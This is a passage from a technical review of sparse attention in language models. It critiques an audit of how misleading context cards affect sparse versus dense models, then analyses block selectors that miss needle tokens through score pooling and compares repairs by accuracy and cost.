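Ren and colleagues explain the pattern with two opposing forces. In signal concentration, the blocks the selector keeps gain influence because the other blocks are gone. In integration loss, discarding blocks cuts the attention between blocks, which weakens signals that depended on it. They argue that the compression ratio decides which force dominates.

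The paper is inconsistent about the trend. The introduction and the later analysis both state that "every cell" moves towards a more positive Δ at higher compression, then count three of four. The table supports three, because Qwen3-8B on SciFact fell from 0.19 to −0.08. The paper also calls that fall a second reversal of sign, but the interval at c = 0.75 runs from −0.18 to 0.02, so the data show one reversal and one effect that shrank to about zero.

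The dense H₃ doesn't depend on the compression ratio, so it cancels when one compares ratios within a row. The rise of 1.24 for Qwen3-8B on SCBench-KV therefore comes only from the sparse H₃ and would remain even if the dense measurement were faulty. A simple possible explanation is that discarding more blocks mostly removes whitespace, since a forced route contains only the card, the fixed prompt, the question and whitespace blocks.

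Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exponential of the label's score is 50 and that of each whitespace token is 0.1. With 20 whitespace blocks in view, the 2,560 whitespace tokens add up to 256 and the label gets 16% of the weight. With five blocks, they add up to 64 and the label gets 44%. Signal concentration may be no more than this effect here. Real documents are not mostly whitespace, so a selector could discard blocks that matter. This effect also doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B showed the opposite result on SciFact.

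### Cards with real evidence

Ren and colleagues repeated the audit with passages instead of the single labels. On SCBench-KV, the correct card contained the key in question and its value, and the wrong card contained a different key-value pair from the same context. All eight estimates of Δ were negative.

| Model and task | c = 0.25 | c = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, SCBench-KV | −2.15 | −2.01 |
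| Llama-3.1-8B, SCBench-KV | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciFact | (−1.36) | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciFact | −0.37 | −0.36 |

These effects are larger than most of the label effects, and wrong passages consistently had less influence under sparse attention than under dense. That fits the eviction tests, where compression made models harder to mislead. However, each estimate is based on 16 questions, and the interval for Qwen3-8B on SciFact at c = 0.25 runs from −2.87 to 0.05.

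It is also unclear what the wrong card contained for SciFact. The main text describes it as evidence for the other verdict, which would support the wrong answer, but the appendix describes it as the first distractor passage, which might simply be off topic. The Llama results on SCBench-KV are identical at both ratios, including the interval (−1.30 to −1.11). The two ratios may have happened to give nearly the same result, or there may have been a copying error.

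The sign also differs from the results on the one-token cards, where three of the eight estimates at these ratios were positive. So Δ for a bare label is a poor guide to Δ for a passage, and users of long-context models would worry about passages.

### The tests planned in advance

Before the audit, Ren and colleagues registered three hypotheses that pooled results across models, tasks and ratios. All three tests were null, with p-values of 0.995, 0.771 and 0.541 after correction for multiple testing. They call this "a feature, not a gap", arguing that positive and negative effects cancel in an average.

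The published estimates don't cancel out, though. The eight one-token values of Δ at c = 0.25 and 0.50 average −0.29, and the eight for real passages average −1.3. Most of the intervals are narrow, so a test for any shift away from zero should probably have detected averages like these. The tests may have been one-sided, checking only for positive effects. Such a test gives a p-value like 0.995 when the effect is clearly negative. If so, the planned hypothesis was that sparse attention would strengthen misleading content, and the data went against it. This is a guess, because Ren and colleagues do not give the exact test for each hypothesis.

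The rest of the audit came after the planned tests failed and is labelled post hoc and exploratory. It includes 32 tests within individual cases, of which 31 found significant effects after correction. These tests concern H₁, H₂ and H₃ under sparse attention, before subtracting the dense effect. They show that a wrong label pushes a sparse model towards the wrong answer, which would also be expected in a dense model because of entrainment. The intervals for Δ in the two tables are for the difference between sparse and dense attention, but they are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

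### What the selector keeps

The forced routes show the effect of a card once it is visible. To measure the selector's own choices, Ren and colleagues counted how often the normal sparse runs kept each card across all layers and heads. The table pools the results for c = 0.25 and c = 0.50. A selector that chose blocks at random would keep 75% of them at c = 0.25 and 50% at c = 0.50, or 62.5% overall.

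| Model and task | Correct card | Wrong card | Filler card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, SCBench-KV | 75.8% | 75.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SCBench-KV | 75.0% | 75.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SciFact | 78.1% | 78.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciFact | 79.2% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

The selector kept correct and wrong cards equally often. It had little basis for telling them apart, since the cards differ only in which label they carry. At the selection stage, the result still counts against one concern that motivated the audit, that a selector might keep misleading content and drop corrective content.

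Ren and colleagues interpret the gap between the labeled cards and the filler card as a preference for meaningful content. But the filler is whitespace, and their selection rule, designed by Ohayon and colleagues, scores a block by its highest query–key score, so one high-scoring label gives a high score to a block with 127 tabs. The gap shows that a possible answer scores higher than a tab, but not how the selector would rank two paragraphs of ordinary prose. For Llama the gap was only 8 to 13 points, and the selector kept even the filler card slightly more often than random choice would have.

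Pooling also hides a difference between the ratios. For Qwen3-8B on SCBench-KV, Ren and colleagues mention that the selector kept the labeled card 99.4% of the time at c = 0.25. If the pooled rate of 75.8% weights the two ratios equally, the rate at c = 0.50 was 2 × 75.8 − 99.4, or about 52%. Half of all blocks survive at that ratio, so the selector kept the card about as often as an arbitrary block. It may still have preferred the card to whitespace, but a selector that keeps a possible answer in only half of its layer and head decisions is not concentrating on it. (The 99.4% might count something else, in which case this subtraction fails.)

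Whitespace may not be neutral either. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) found that a long run of one repeated token can attract attention much like the first token of a prompt. The first attention layer does not distinguish such a run from a first token, and a few neurons then give the repeated tokens the very large vectors that create attention sinks. The evidence comes mainly from Llama-2, with similar patterns in other Llama models and Mistral. If Qwen3 or Llama-3.1 behaves this way on runs of 128 tabs, the filler card and the whitespace blocks would themselves attract attention weight, and the label in the middle of a card would also interrupt a run.

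In a check with eight questions, H₃ was positive whether the filler was tabs (0.093) or spaces (0.122). The check compared only two kinds of whitespace, and Ren and colleagues themselves conclude that filler is not neutral.

### The isolation test

The evidence for integration loss comes from an experiment on Qwen3-8B with SCBench-KV. Ren and colleagues kept attention dense but isolated the wrong card, so that its tokens could attend only to one another and no other token could attend to them. H₃ fell from 4.48 to zero in all 1,536 runs. They present the values 4.48 (dense), 4.09 (sparse) and 0 (isolated) as a dose-response curve and take this as direct evidence that lost links between blocks weaken a card's influence.

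The zero was certain before the experiment because attention is the only way for information to move between positions in a transformer. If no other token can attend to the card, changing its label cannot affect the position where the model answers, so the margin stays the same. This would be true of any text in any transformer. The test is still a useful check that the code applies the mask correctly.

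Without the zero, the dose-response curve has two points, 4.48 and 4.09. The isolated card is also not a model for the sparse measurement, because the sparse H₃ comes from routes that admit the wrong card. Isolating the card from the answer as well cannot test the claim that a card loses influence because other links are missing, even though the answer can still read it.

The sparse runs may also have cut few links between blocks. According to the appendix, selection applies "at the final query row", meaning the last token of the prompt. If earlier tokens still attended to everything, the links among earlier blocks would have stayed intact, and a token near the end could have attended to a hidden card and passed its label to the last one.

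### Two arms that measure different things

A more serious problem is that the correct card stays visible throughout the dense half of the audit but not the sparse half. There, the route that admits the wrong card and the route that admits the filler card both hide it. So Δ mixes the effect of discarding blocks with the effect of hiding the correct answer's label.

A hypothetical model shows how much this could matter. Its margin is 3 when it follows the wrong card, −3 when it follows the correct card and 0 when neither is visible. In the sparse half, either the wrong card alone or no label is visible, so H₃ is 3 − 0 = 3. In the dense half, the model follows the correct card once the wrong label is removed, so its margin is −3. If it follows the wrong card when both are visible, the dense H₃ is 3 − (−3) = 6 and Δ is 3 − 6 = −3. If it follows the correct card, the dense H₃ is −3 − (−3) = 0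 and Δ is 3 − 0 = 3.

This model's response to the cards it can see never changes, yet Δ is large and can be positive or negative. The negative estimates for real passages could arise this way. A dense model that sees the right key and value may be very confident, so the wrong passage can lower its margin a lot, while a sparse model that sees neither starts with a margin near zero.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that one half replaces a block and the other replaces a token. They argue that the two operations agree to within 0.044 logits when nothing is discarded (c = 0). But at c = 0 all the cards are visible on every route, so admitting the wrong card is the same as admitting the filler card. Route substitution would therefore give an H₃ of exactly 0, while editing the text gives 4.48 for Qwen3-8B on SCBench-KV.

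The 0.044 comes from a different comparison, which they describe correctly elsewhere. They ran the same dense computation through their own modified attention code and a standard fast implementation, and the values of H₃ differed by 0.044 on average. That rules out a large software error, but it doesn't show that the two ways of measuring H₃ are equivalent.

The preprint also names different software for the dense half in the main text (the modified code) and the appendix (the standard implementation). A mismatch of 0.044 would hardly matter for an estimate of −0.73, but it would be about a quarter the size of the estimates of 0.16 and 0.19, and more than half the size of those of 0.08 and −0.08.

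### A repaired design

The audit's rotated labels, six orders and routes of equal size remove sources of error, and later experiments could reuse them. The sparse H₃ of 4.09 shows that one stray label can strongly sway a sparse model. The change across compression ratios doesn't depend on the dense half, so it is reasonable to believe that a visible label became more influential for Qwen3-8B on SCBench-KV as blocks disappeared, whatever the cause. The audit set out to measure how much of Δ comes from sparse attention, but it does not establish this.

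The simplest repair is to make the same edit in both halves. In the sparse half, the experimenter would record the selector's natural route, replace the wrong label with filler, and rerun the model with the route held fixed. In the dense half, the experimenter would make the edit with every block visible. The correct card would then be hidden only where the selector had dropped it. A further run in which the selector chooses again after the edit would show whether the wrong label also changes which other blocks are selected.

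Ordinary sentences should replace the whitespace in both the filler card and the blocks that pad the routes. The prompts should also have a stated length, ideally close to the 125,000-token average of the original SCBench-KV prompts. Reporting the sparse and dense values of H₃ separately for each case would show whether a Δ of −0.73 is a tenth of the dense effect or most of it.

A graded version of the isolation test could look for integration loss. The mask would cut the links between a card and the other blocks but let the answer position read the card directly, so nothing would force the result to zero. An experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, suggests that there is something to find. They divided long prompts into blocks that could not attend to one another, while the last block,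 normally the question, could attend to all of them. Qwen3-8B's average score on LongBench fell from 37.85 to between 17 and 18.5 for all but one of the ways they tried of dividing the text. (Splitting at the ends of sentences was worse still, at 9.52.)

The damage depended on the task. With the best way of dividing the text, the summarization score fell only from 24.01 to 22.81, but the score for synthetic tasks fell from 66.99 to 3.65. Lost links between blocks may not explain all of the damage. Models also behave strangely at the start of a block that cannot attend to earlier text, and the developers added special tokens there to compensate. A repaired audit would need the same precaution. It would also need passages that depend on other blocks, because a card with one label and 127 tabs contains almost nothing to integrate.

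## When the selector misses the token a head attends to

Ren and colleagues found that discarding blocks can change how much a passage influences an answer, but they chose the routes themselves. In ordinary use, the selector chooses the route within a budget that the developers fixed before release. Zhang and Chen tested released sparse models at that budget. They changed which blocks the selector picked and measured how much accuracy the models regained.

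Their main test is multi-key retrieval, the hardest needle task in RULER. The prompt is a long list of lines that each pair one random identifier (the key) with another (the value), and the model must give the value of one key. Every line has the same format as the needle, the line that holds the answer. Finding one supplier's notice period in a contract that lists 500 suppliers, each with its own period, would be a similar problem.

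A sparse model can do poorly on multi-key retrieval even when its average score is close to a dense model's. Zhao and colleagues reported that InfLLM-V2 keeps 98.1% of dense performance, based on average RULER scores at 32,000 tokens of 82.62 for the sparse model and 84.26 for a dense model with the same training. On multi-key retrieval alone, the sparse model scored 62 and the dense model scored 92. The same InfLLM-V2 parameters scored 98 when run with dense attention.

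### How a pooled score ranks blocks

InfLLM-V2-8B and MiniCPM4.1-8B, the models in the main experiments, have 32 layers with 32 query heads each. To save memory, each group of 16 query heads shares one set of keys and values. A key–value head is one such set together with its group of query heads. Each model has two key–value heads per layer, or 64 in all, and the selector picks one set of blocks for each.

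Every query attends to 96 blocks of 64 tokens. The forced set takes up 34 of these, most of them for a local window of 2,048 tokens, and the selector chooses the other 62. The 96 blocks hold 6,144 tokens, which is 19% of a 32K prompt and 9% of a 64K one.

Computing the attention mass of a block exactly would mean reading all of its keys, so the selector works from averages. It averages the keys in windows of 32 consecutive tokens, with a new window starting every 16 tokens. Each query head treats the averaged keys as ordinary keys and takes a softmax over the windows. The selector adds up the results for the 16 query heads and gives each block the highest total among its windows:

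c = max over the block's windows of [softmax(q₁ · k̄ / √d) + … + softmax(q₁₆ · k̄ / √d)]

In the pooled block score, k̄ is the average key of a window and q₁ to q₁₆ are the queries of the group. A query's dot product with k̄ equals the average of its dot products with the window's 32 keys, so the selector averages the scores before it applies the exponential. Attention applies the exponential to each token's score first, which lets one high score dominate the sum, whereas pooling averages that score away before the softmax.

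### An oracle with the same budget

When a sparse model misses the needle, the budget may be too small to hold all the blocks that matter, or the selector may have ranked the needle's block too low. To tell which, Zhang and Chen built an oracle that computes dense attention, adds up each block's attention mass over the 16 query heads, and fills the 62 free slots with the blocks that have the most. The forced blocks and the budget stay the same. If accuracy recovers, the budget was large enough and the selector's ranking caused the miss. The oracle reads every key and so saves no computation, which makes it useful only for diagnosis.

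The table shows percent accuracy on multi-key retrieval over 1,000 prompts not used to design the experiment. The question tokens are the last 128 tokens of the prompt.

| Which blocks the model reads | InfLLM-V2-8B, 32K | MiniCPM4.1-8B, 32K | MiniCPM4.1-8B, 64K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selector's choice | 63.1 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Oracle's choice for the answer tokens | 85.4 | 89.2 | 80.0 |
| Oracle's choice for the question and answer tokens | 95.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
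| All blocks in three heads, selector's choice elsewhere | 96.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| All blocks in the other 61 heads, selector's choice in the three | 65.2 | 91.5 | 61.8 |
| All blocks in every head (dense) | 97.8 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

On MiniCPM4.1-8B at 64K, the oracle raised accuracy from 54.1% to 97.5%, about the same as dense attention's 97.1% (a difference of four prompts in 1,000). The model could have found nearly all of the needles without reading more text.

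Using the oracle to select blocks only while the model writes its answer recovered 60% of the loss in that case and 38% on the same model at 32K. Using it for the question tokens as well recovered the rest. So part of the failure happens during prefill, when the question tokens should collect information from the matching line.

In other cases the budget was too small as well. The next results come from 200 prompts each.

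| Model and prompt length | Selector's choice | Oracle in every head | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NOSA-8B, 32K | 18.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| InfLLMv2-8B (retrained version), 32K | 23.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| InfLLM-V2-8B, 64K | 16.0 | 69.0 | 82.5 |

The retrained model reads only 64 blocks per query, and 64K tokens is twice the length InfLLM-V2-8B was trained for. The oracle still recovered most of the loss in both cases. A better ranking by mass could not recover the remaining 7 and 13.5 points.

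A larger budget can also compensate for a ranking error. Quadrupling the number of blocks in three layers of InfLLM-V2-8B, without changing the selector's ranking, raised accuracy to 97.2%, so the needle's block was evidently not far down the ranking. The oracle result shows that the developers' budget would have been enough with a better ranking.

Two other groups found similar results with their own oracles. *COBS* (Tian, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) kept the NSA design but replaced only its ranking of blocks with a ranking by true attention mass. On 11 RULER tasks at 32K, NSA's own selector scored 0.300 out of 1, the oracle scored 0.901, and dense attention scored 0.904. *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (Wang, Razanajato and colleagues, 2026) selected up to 2,048 single tokens by their attention mass, averaged over heads. On Qwen3.5-9B, this stayed within 0.48 points of dense attention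 at lengths from 4K to 100K.

Keeping the most mass doesn't guarantee the best answer, as all three papers acknowledge. Tian and colleagues derive the exact change in a head's output when a selector drops blocks:

dense output − sparse output = [P₁(v₁ − o) + P₂(v₂ − o) + …] / (1 − τ)

The sum runs over the dropped blocks. P is a block's share of the attention mass, v is the attention-weighted average of its value vectors, o is the dense output, and τ is the total mass dropped. When only one token is dropped, this is the blocking formula from the contract example. The oracle ignores the values, so it could also drop a token like "ninety". Ignoring the values did little harm on these retrieval tasks, presumably because the heads that copy a needle put most of their weight on it.

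### Three blind heads

Zhang and Chen then corrected one head at a time. In InfLLM-V2-8B, giving dense attention to only the first of a layer's two key–value heads raised accuracy by 15.5 points in layer 9, 23.0 in layer 16 and 17.0 in layer 22. Correcting any one of the other 61 heads raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, and correcting three random heads together did not change it.

They call these three heads "blind heads". A blind head attends to the needle whenever the needle's block is visible, but its selector usually leaves that block out. In the masking experiments, researchers disabled retrieval heads in dense models to test whether retrieval failed. Here the selector already keeps the heads from attending to the needle, and the experiment restores their access.

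The three gains add up to 55.5 points, but the gap between the sparse and dense models is only about 35 points, so repairing one head recovers some of the same loss as repairing another. Repairing all three is close to sufficient in every case. On MiniCPM4.1-8B at 32K, giving the other 61 heads dense attention while the three stayed blind recovered about half of the loss, so the model has another, partial way to find the needle at that length. The same change recovered 18% at 64K, and only 6% on InfLLM-V2-8B.

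The same three heads lead the list in all four InfLLM-V2 checkpoints and in NOSA-8B. These models share a backbone, so their agreement is closer to one finding than to five independent ones. Zhang and Chen name this as a limitation.

### Finding the heads without trying each one

Testing heads one at a time is slow and can miss heads that matter only in combination. Zhang and Chen therefore built a calibration probe. They use teacher forcing, feeding the model the correct answer token by token, so that every head is tested on the same retrieval at the same step, even if the model would have answered incorrectly.

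One quantity the probe computes is the needle attention that a head forfeits:

F = (oracle's recall − selector's recall) × attention on the needle's block

Recall is the fraction of steps at which the selection includes the needle's block. In an invented example where the oracle keeps the block at 90% of steps, the selector keeps it at 20%, and the head gives it half of its attention, F is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The table shows the results on InfLLM-V2-8B when Zhang and Chen ranked the heads in different ways and repaired the top three by scoring blocks more precisely.

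| Ranking | Layers of the top three heads | Accuracy after repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | – | 65.5 |
| Forfeited attention | 9, 16, 22 | 98.0 |
| Lost recall only | 6, 6, 9 | 82.0 |
| Attention on the needle only | 22, 26, 26 | 80.5 |
| Retrieval score from the masking experiments | 22, 26, 29 | 81.0 |

A head's selector can often miss the needle without any loss, because the head would have given the needle little attention. The heads that attend most to the needle tend to be those whose selector already finds it. Choosing heads by retrieval score favors these heads and misses two of the three that need repair.

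The other quantity, the fix gain, estimates how much a repair would change the answer. Zhang and Chen give each head a gate α that blends its output under the selector with its output under dense attention:

output(α) = sparse output + α × (dense output − sparse output)

The model is the released sparse one when every gate is 0 and dense when every gate is 1. They move all the gates from 0 to 1 together and, at 16 points along this path, calculate how fast the log-probability of the correct answer changes with each head's gate. Averaging these rates for a head gives the integral along the path, which is the head's share of what dense attention restores. The fix gain is the absolute value of this share, averaged over the calibration prompts.

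Two invented cases show why measuring only at the start, with both gates at 0, would mislead. Suppose dense attention adds 4 to the log-probability, but only if two heads both have it, so the gain is 4α₁α₂. Moving either gate alone from 0 does nothing, so both heads seem irrelevant. Now suppose either head is enough, so the gain is 4[1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)]. At the start, each head seems to be worth the full 4, or 8 in total. Measuring along the path where both gates move together gives each head 2 in both cases, which adds up to the true gain of 4.

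The calculation ignores how the selections change as the gates move. On eight further models, the shares added up to between 61% and 89% of the true gain. The score also ignores the sign of the effect, so a head whose repair lowers the log-probability can score as high as one whose repair raises it. Keeping the sign was worse. In an earlier version of the score, the signed average ranked the blind head of layer 9 last of 64 because its large positive and negative estimated effects cancelled out.

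A high fix gain is therefore only a reason to test a head. To choose how many heads to repair, Zhang and Chen lower a fix-gain threshold step by step, give dense attention to every head above it, and stop when the model has recovered 90% of the gap on the calibration prompts. On the InfLLM-V2 models, this rule selects two to four heads. Zhang and Chen then test the selected heads on new prompts.

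Calibration prompts need to include lookalikes of the needle. In the usual needle test, which places a single needle among repeated filler sentences, the measure of forfeited attention flagged no heads.

### Why averaging hides one decisive token

Zhang and Chen explain the misses with a model of two blocks, each of L tokens. In the needle's block, one token scores Δ above a baseline shared by the others. In a competing block, every token scores δ above that baseline. The competing block is like a line about another supplier, where every word is mildly relevant to the question but none answers it.

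Δ is a logit gap, the difference between two attention scores in one head before the softmax, not a share of attention. Ren and colleagues used Δ differently, for the difference between sparse and dense effects. A gap of 8 gives one token e⁸ (about 2,981) times the weight of another. In this example, L = 64, δ = 1, Δ = 8, the averaging window is w = 16 tokens, and the baseline is 0.

| | Needle's block | Competing block |
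| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention scores | 8 for one token, 0 for 63 | 1 for all 64 |
| Sum of the exponentials (true mass) | 63 + 2,981 = 3,044 | 64 × 2.72 = 174 |
| Average score of the best window | 8 / 16 = 0.5 | 1 |

The needle's block has 17 times the competitor's true mass, so the oracle keeps it, but the pooled score ranks it below the competitor. One such competitor can't push the needle's block out when there are 62 free slots. But a 64K prompt full of similar lines has about 1,000 blocks, and the needle's block is dropped once 62 of them rank higher. This also explains why the loss grows with prompt length.

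More generally, the needle's block has the greater mass when Δ exceeds ln(1 + L(e^δ − 1)), which is 4.7 here, but the pooled score ranks it lower when Δ is below wδ, which is 16. Pooling therefore makes the selector miss needles whose Δ is between these limits. The released models average over 32 tokens, which raises the upper limit to 32.

The blind heads fit this explanation, since a pooled score detects blocks in which many tokens score high. In layer 9, the needle token typically scored 21.4 above the other tokens in its block. Averaged over 32 tokens, that lead shrinks to 0.67, and the rest of the block scored 0.6 below a typical window. The pooled score therefore barely distinguished the needle's block from any other, and the selector kept the block at only 19% of steps. One of the heads in layer 26 had a smaller needle lead, 18.4, but its selector found the block 98% of the time because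 the neighboring tokens also scored 11.7 above a typical window.

Dilution accounts for most of the misses in the three heads. Some other misses occur when the 16 query heads vote, because only a few of them attend to the needle and the rest can outvote them.

Tian and colleagues reach the same conclusion by expanding the logarithm of a block's mass into a series. The first term is the average score, which is all that existing selectors estimate. The next is half the variance of the scores within the block, and their method, COBS, stores a compressed summary from which to estimate it. This raised the RULER average from 0.300 to 0.820. In the two-block example, though, the estimate for the needle's block would be 0.125 + 0.49 = 0.62, still below the competitor's 1. It would exceed 1 only when Δ is above about 10.4, so the variance term would be enough at the lead of 21.4 in layer 9 but not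 at leads below 10.4.

### Repairs and what they cost

If pooling is the problem, a score that keeps every token separate should work even when it is imprecise. Zhang and Chen tested this with a scorer that stores a second copy of the flagged heads' keys, rounded to 4 bits per number. It computes attention over the rounded keys, adds up the mass of each block and selects blocks up to the usual budget. The model attends to the selected blocks with its original keys. If rounding changes every score by at most e, the logarithm of a block's mass changes by at most e, so two blocks keep their order as long as their log masses differ by more than 2e. In the example they differ by 2.86, so errors of up to 1.4 would not change their order.

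Selecting blocks with keys rounded to 4 bits kept the needle's block as often as using exact keys did. When Zhang and Chen applied the same rule to averaged keys in the same heads, accuracy fell below that of the original selector. This is good causal evidence for the dilution account, because the two runs differ only in how they summarize the keys.

The repairs also affected other tasks. The table below covers InfLLM-V2-8B at 32K. Common words is a RULER task that asks for the most frequent words in a list, and PopQA asks factual questions with retrieved passages. The last column gives the bytes the model reads per cached token at each decoding step, excluding the selected blocks.

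| Method | Multi-key | Common words | PopQA | Bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original selector | 63.1 | 45.5 | 41.2 | 1,024 |
| Dense attention in the three heads | 96.0 | 33.9 | 38.0 | 2,512 |
| Four times the budget in three layers | 97.2 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 2,140 |
| 4-bit scorer, every token | 94.7 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 1,168 |
| 4-bit scorer, question and answer tokens | 95.1 | 45.7 | 37.2 | 1,168 |
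| 4-bit scorer, answer tokens only | 85.6 | 45.6 | 41.0 | 1,168 |
| Dense attention in every head | 97.8 | 51.6 | 39.5 | 32,768 |

Dense attention in the three heads lowered the common-words score from 45.5 to 33.9. Zhang and Chen suggest that when an answer depends on many tokens, the selector's choice may already give these heads a better summary than dense attention does. That can't be the full explanation, because dense attention in all 64 heads scored highest of the methods in the table. One possible reason is that developers trained the model with all of its heads sparse and can also run it with all of them dense, but they didn't train it with a mixture. Mostly different heads limit the common-words task. When Zhang and Chen used the task's own prompts to choose 16 heads and ran the scorer in those heads for question and answer tokens, the common-words score rose to 52.7 and multi-key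 retrieval stayed at 94.2.

On PopQA the original sparse model beat the dense one, 41.2 to 39.5, a gap of about ten examples out of 600, all drawn from only 100 questions. The gap was larger on MiniCPM4.1-8B at 64K, in a task that requires tracking the values of variables, where the sparse model scored 74.4 and the dense model 46.9. Using dense attention in the three heads lowered the sparse model's score to 60.9. Dense attention is therefore not always the right standard for judging a selector, and a repair that makes the model more like its dense version can bring back the dense version's mistakes.

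Across 17 kinds of task, the scorer limited to answer tokens gained 2.5 points on average and was the only method that never lost more than a point. Zhang and Chen recommend it when the workload is unknown. Dense attention in the three heads gained 3.7 points on average but lost 12.5 on its worst task.

The repairs add little computing time. With dense attention in the three heads, the model kept 84 to 89% of sparse attention's reduction in time to first token for prompts of 32K to 128K tokens. At 128K, attention during prefill took 13.04 seconds in the dense model, 5.61 in the sparse model, 6.23 with the three heads dense, and 7.13 with the scorer running at every prompt token.

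Locating the heads helps more with diagnosis than with repair. Loki, an earlier method that scores each token from a compressed key, reached 96.0% on MiniCPM4.1-8B at 64K when it ran in every head, about the same as the targeted repairs. Zhang and Chen conclude that targeting mainly saves memory. Quest, which estimates the highest score a block could contain from the extremes of its keys, reached 22.0%, compared with 55.5% for the original selector on the same prompts.

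### Other block selectors

Zhang and Chen ran the probe and the threshold rule unchanged on models with other selectors. For comparison, they also gave dense attention to the same number of random heads, and to the same number of echo heads. A method called RazorAttention identifies echo heads by looking for heads that attend back to earlier copies of the current token in repeated random text.

| Model and selector | Flagged heads | Dense | Original selector | Flagged heads dense | Echo heads dense | Random heads dense |
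| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, SeerAttention-R | 18 of 288 | 98.7 | 29.8 | 97.7 | 69.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, SeerAttention-R | 5 of 320 | 99.7 | 54.5 | 96.9 | 64.1 | 54.6 |
| NSA-8B | 4 of 64 | 98.1 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 68.2 | 13.5 |
| Dash-8B, DashAttention | 13 of 64 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MoBA | 513 of 1,152 | 94.4 | 21.1 | 89.6 | 85.9 | 50.5 |

On Qwen3-8B with SeerAttention-R, using dense attention in 6% of the key–value heads recovered nearly all of the loss, while using it in random heads recovered almost none. Using it in echo heads recovered a little over half, so a score computed without reference to the selector finds some of the heads that need dense attention.

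The controls give a weaker result for Dash-8B. Random heads recovered about three quarters of the loss, more than the echo heads did. Zhang and Chen point out that a random set of 13 heads often includes a blind one. By simple counting, the chance of including at least one of the three blind heads is about half.

MoBA scores long blocks by their average key, separately for each query head, so the units in its row are query heads. The row shows single-needle retrieval because the MoBA models could hardly do multi-key retrieval even with dense attention. The rule flagged 45% of the heads, and echo heads did almost as well. On a smaller MoBA model, echo heads did better, at 87.6 against 80.0. So the three-head pattern in the InfLLM-V2 models does not hold for sparse attention in general, and a selector can also spread its errors over hundreds of heads.

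Dilution is a less certain explanation for the losses under SeerAttention-R. The proof covers scores that depend on the average key. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) describes a small trained network, or gate, that sees the maximum and minimum of the keys in each block as well as their average, so it can in principle register an unusual key. The gate was trained on mathematical reasoning, and the paper reports almost no loss of accuracy with 4,000 tokens in view. The paper's oracle needed only 2,000, so there too the gate ranked blocks less well than true attention would.

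Some of the loss also appears in more realistic tests. OpenAI's MRCR benchmark asks a model to return one of several similar pieces of writing from a long conversation. On Qwen3-8B, the SeerAttention-R gate lowered the score from 36.0 to 29.2. Using dense attention in the 18 flagged heads, which were chosen on synthetic prompts, raised it to 33.2, while using dense attention in random heads gave 29.3. On Qwen3-14B, the gate lowered the score by 2.5 points, and the flagged heads recovered none of the loss. In most of the other realistic tests on the InfLLM-V2 models, the original selector scored within two points of dense attention. The exception was LongFuncEval, which tests function calling. At 64K, the original selector scored 39.7 and dense attention scored 48.3, and the scorer recovered most of the difference.

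### Selectors that score single tokens

DeepSeek's indexer scores each earlier token separately, so a needle is not averaged with the tokens around it. Zhang and Chen tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on multi-key retrieval with its usual 2,048 selected tokens and with every token selected. It scored 100.0% in both settings at 32K and 64K. At 128K, it scored 100.0% with 2,048 tokens and 98.0% with every token. LongCat-Flash-Lite-Sparse, which also selects individual tokens, scored within 0.1 points of its dense score at 32K and 64K.

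These results show no multi-key loss, but the scores are so close to the maximum that a small loss would be hard to detect. Differences from the block-selector results could also come from the model rather than the selector, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than the 8-billion-parameter models in the other experiments.

Changing the selector within one model is a cleaner test. In *HISA*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer, without retraining, with a selector that ranks blocks of 128 tokens by their average indexing key. This block selector did substantially worse on needle tests and LongBench than HISA, their two-stage selector, which closely matched the original indexer. The budget was 2,048 tokens in each case, but the block selector had to take them as 16 whole blocks, while a token selector can choose each token separately. The drop could therefore come from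 averaging the keys, from selecting whole blocks, or from both. An oracle that picks the 16 blocks with the most attention mass would separate these causes.

Zhang and Chen write that no head can be blind under DeepSeek's design, because all heads in a layer share one selection. This is true of blindness as they define it, but the shared selection can still miss tokens. *MISA* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 128 query heads in a layer of DeepSeek-V3.2 all read the same 2,048 tokens. If a token matters to only two or three of those heads, the combined score may leave it out, much as the other heads in a group of 16 can outvote the one that attends to the needle. The perfect multi-key scores suggest that this is rare for needles, but those tests don't cover tokens that matter less visibly.

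Scoring every token is slow. At 64K tokens, Xu and colleagues measured 5.6 milliseconds for the indexer and 1.6 for the attention that follows it. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) also attributes most of the decoding time at long context to the selector. Engineers are therefore looking for shortcuts, some of which bring back averaging. HISA first ranks blocks by their average key and then scores only the tokens in the best blocks. *AttentionIndex* (2026) tested this shortcut on GLM-5.3 at about a million tokens and reports that, with 24,000 candidate tokens, HISA recovered 67% of the tokens the full indexer would have selected. The paper's own method recovered 90%. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) uses the same approach as the 4-bit scorer, ranking blocks by attention mass from a low-precision scan of every key.

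This recall measures agreement with the indexer. The missing third may be tokens that no answer depended on, or it may include the line in the supplier schedule that the question asked about. Testing multi-key retrieval with and without the shortcut, at the length where recall falls, would show which is the case.

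## Sparse attention maps as explanations

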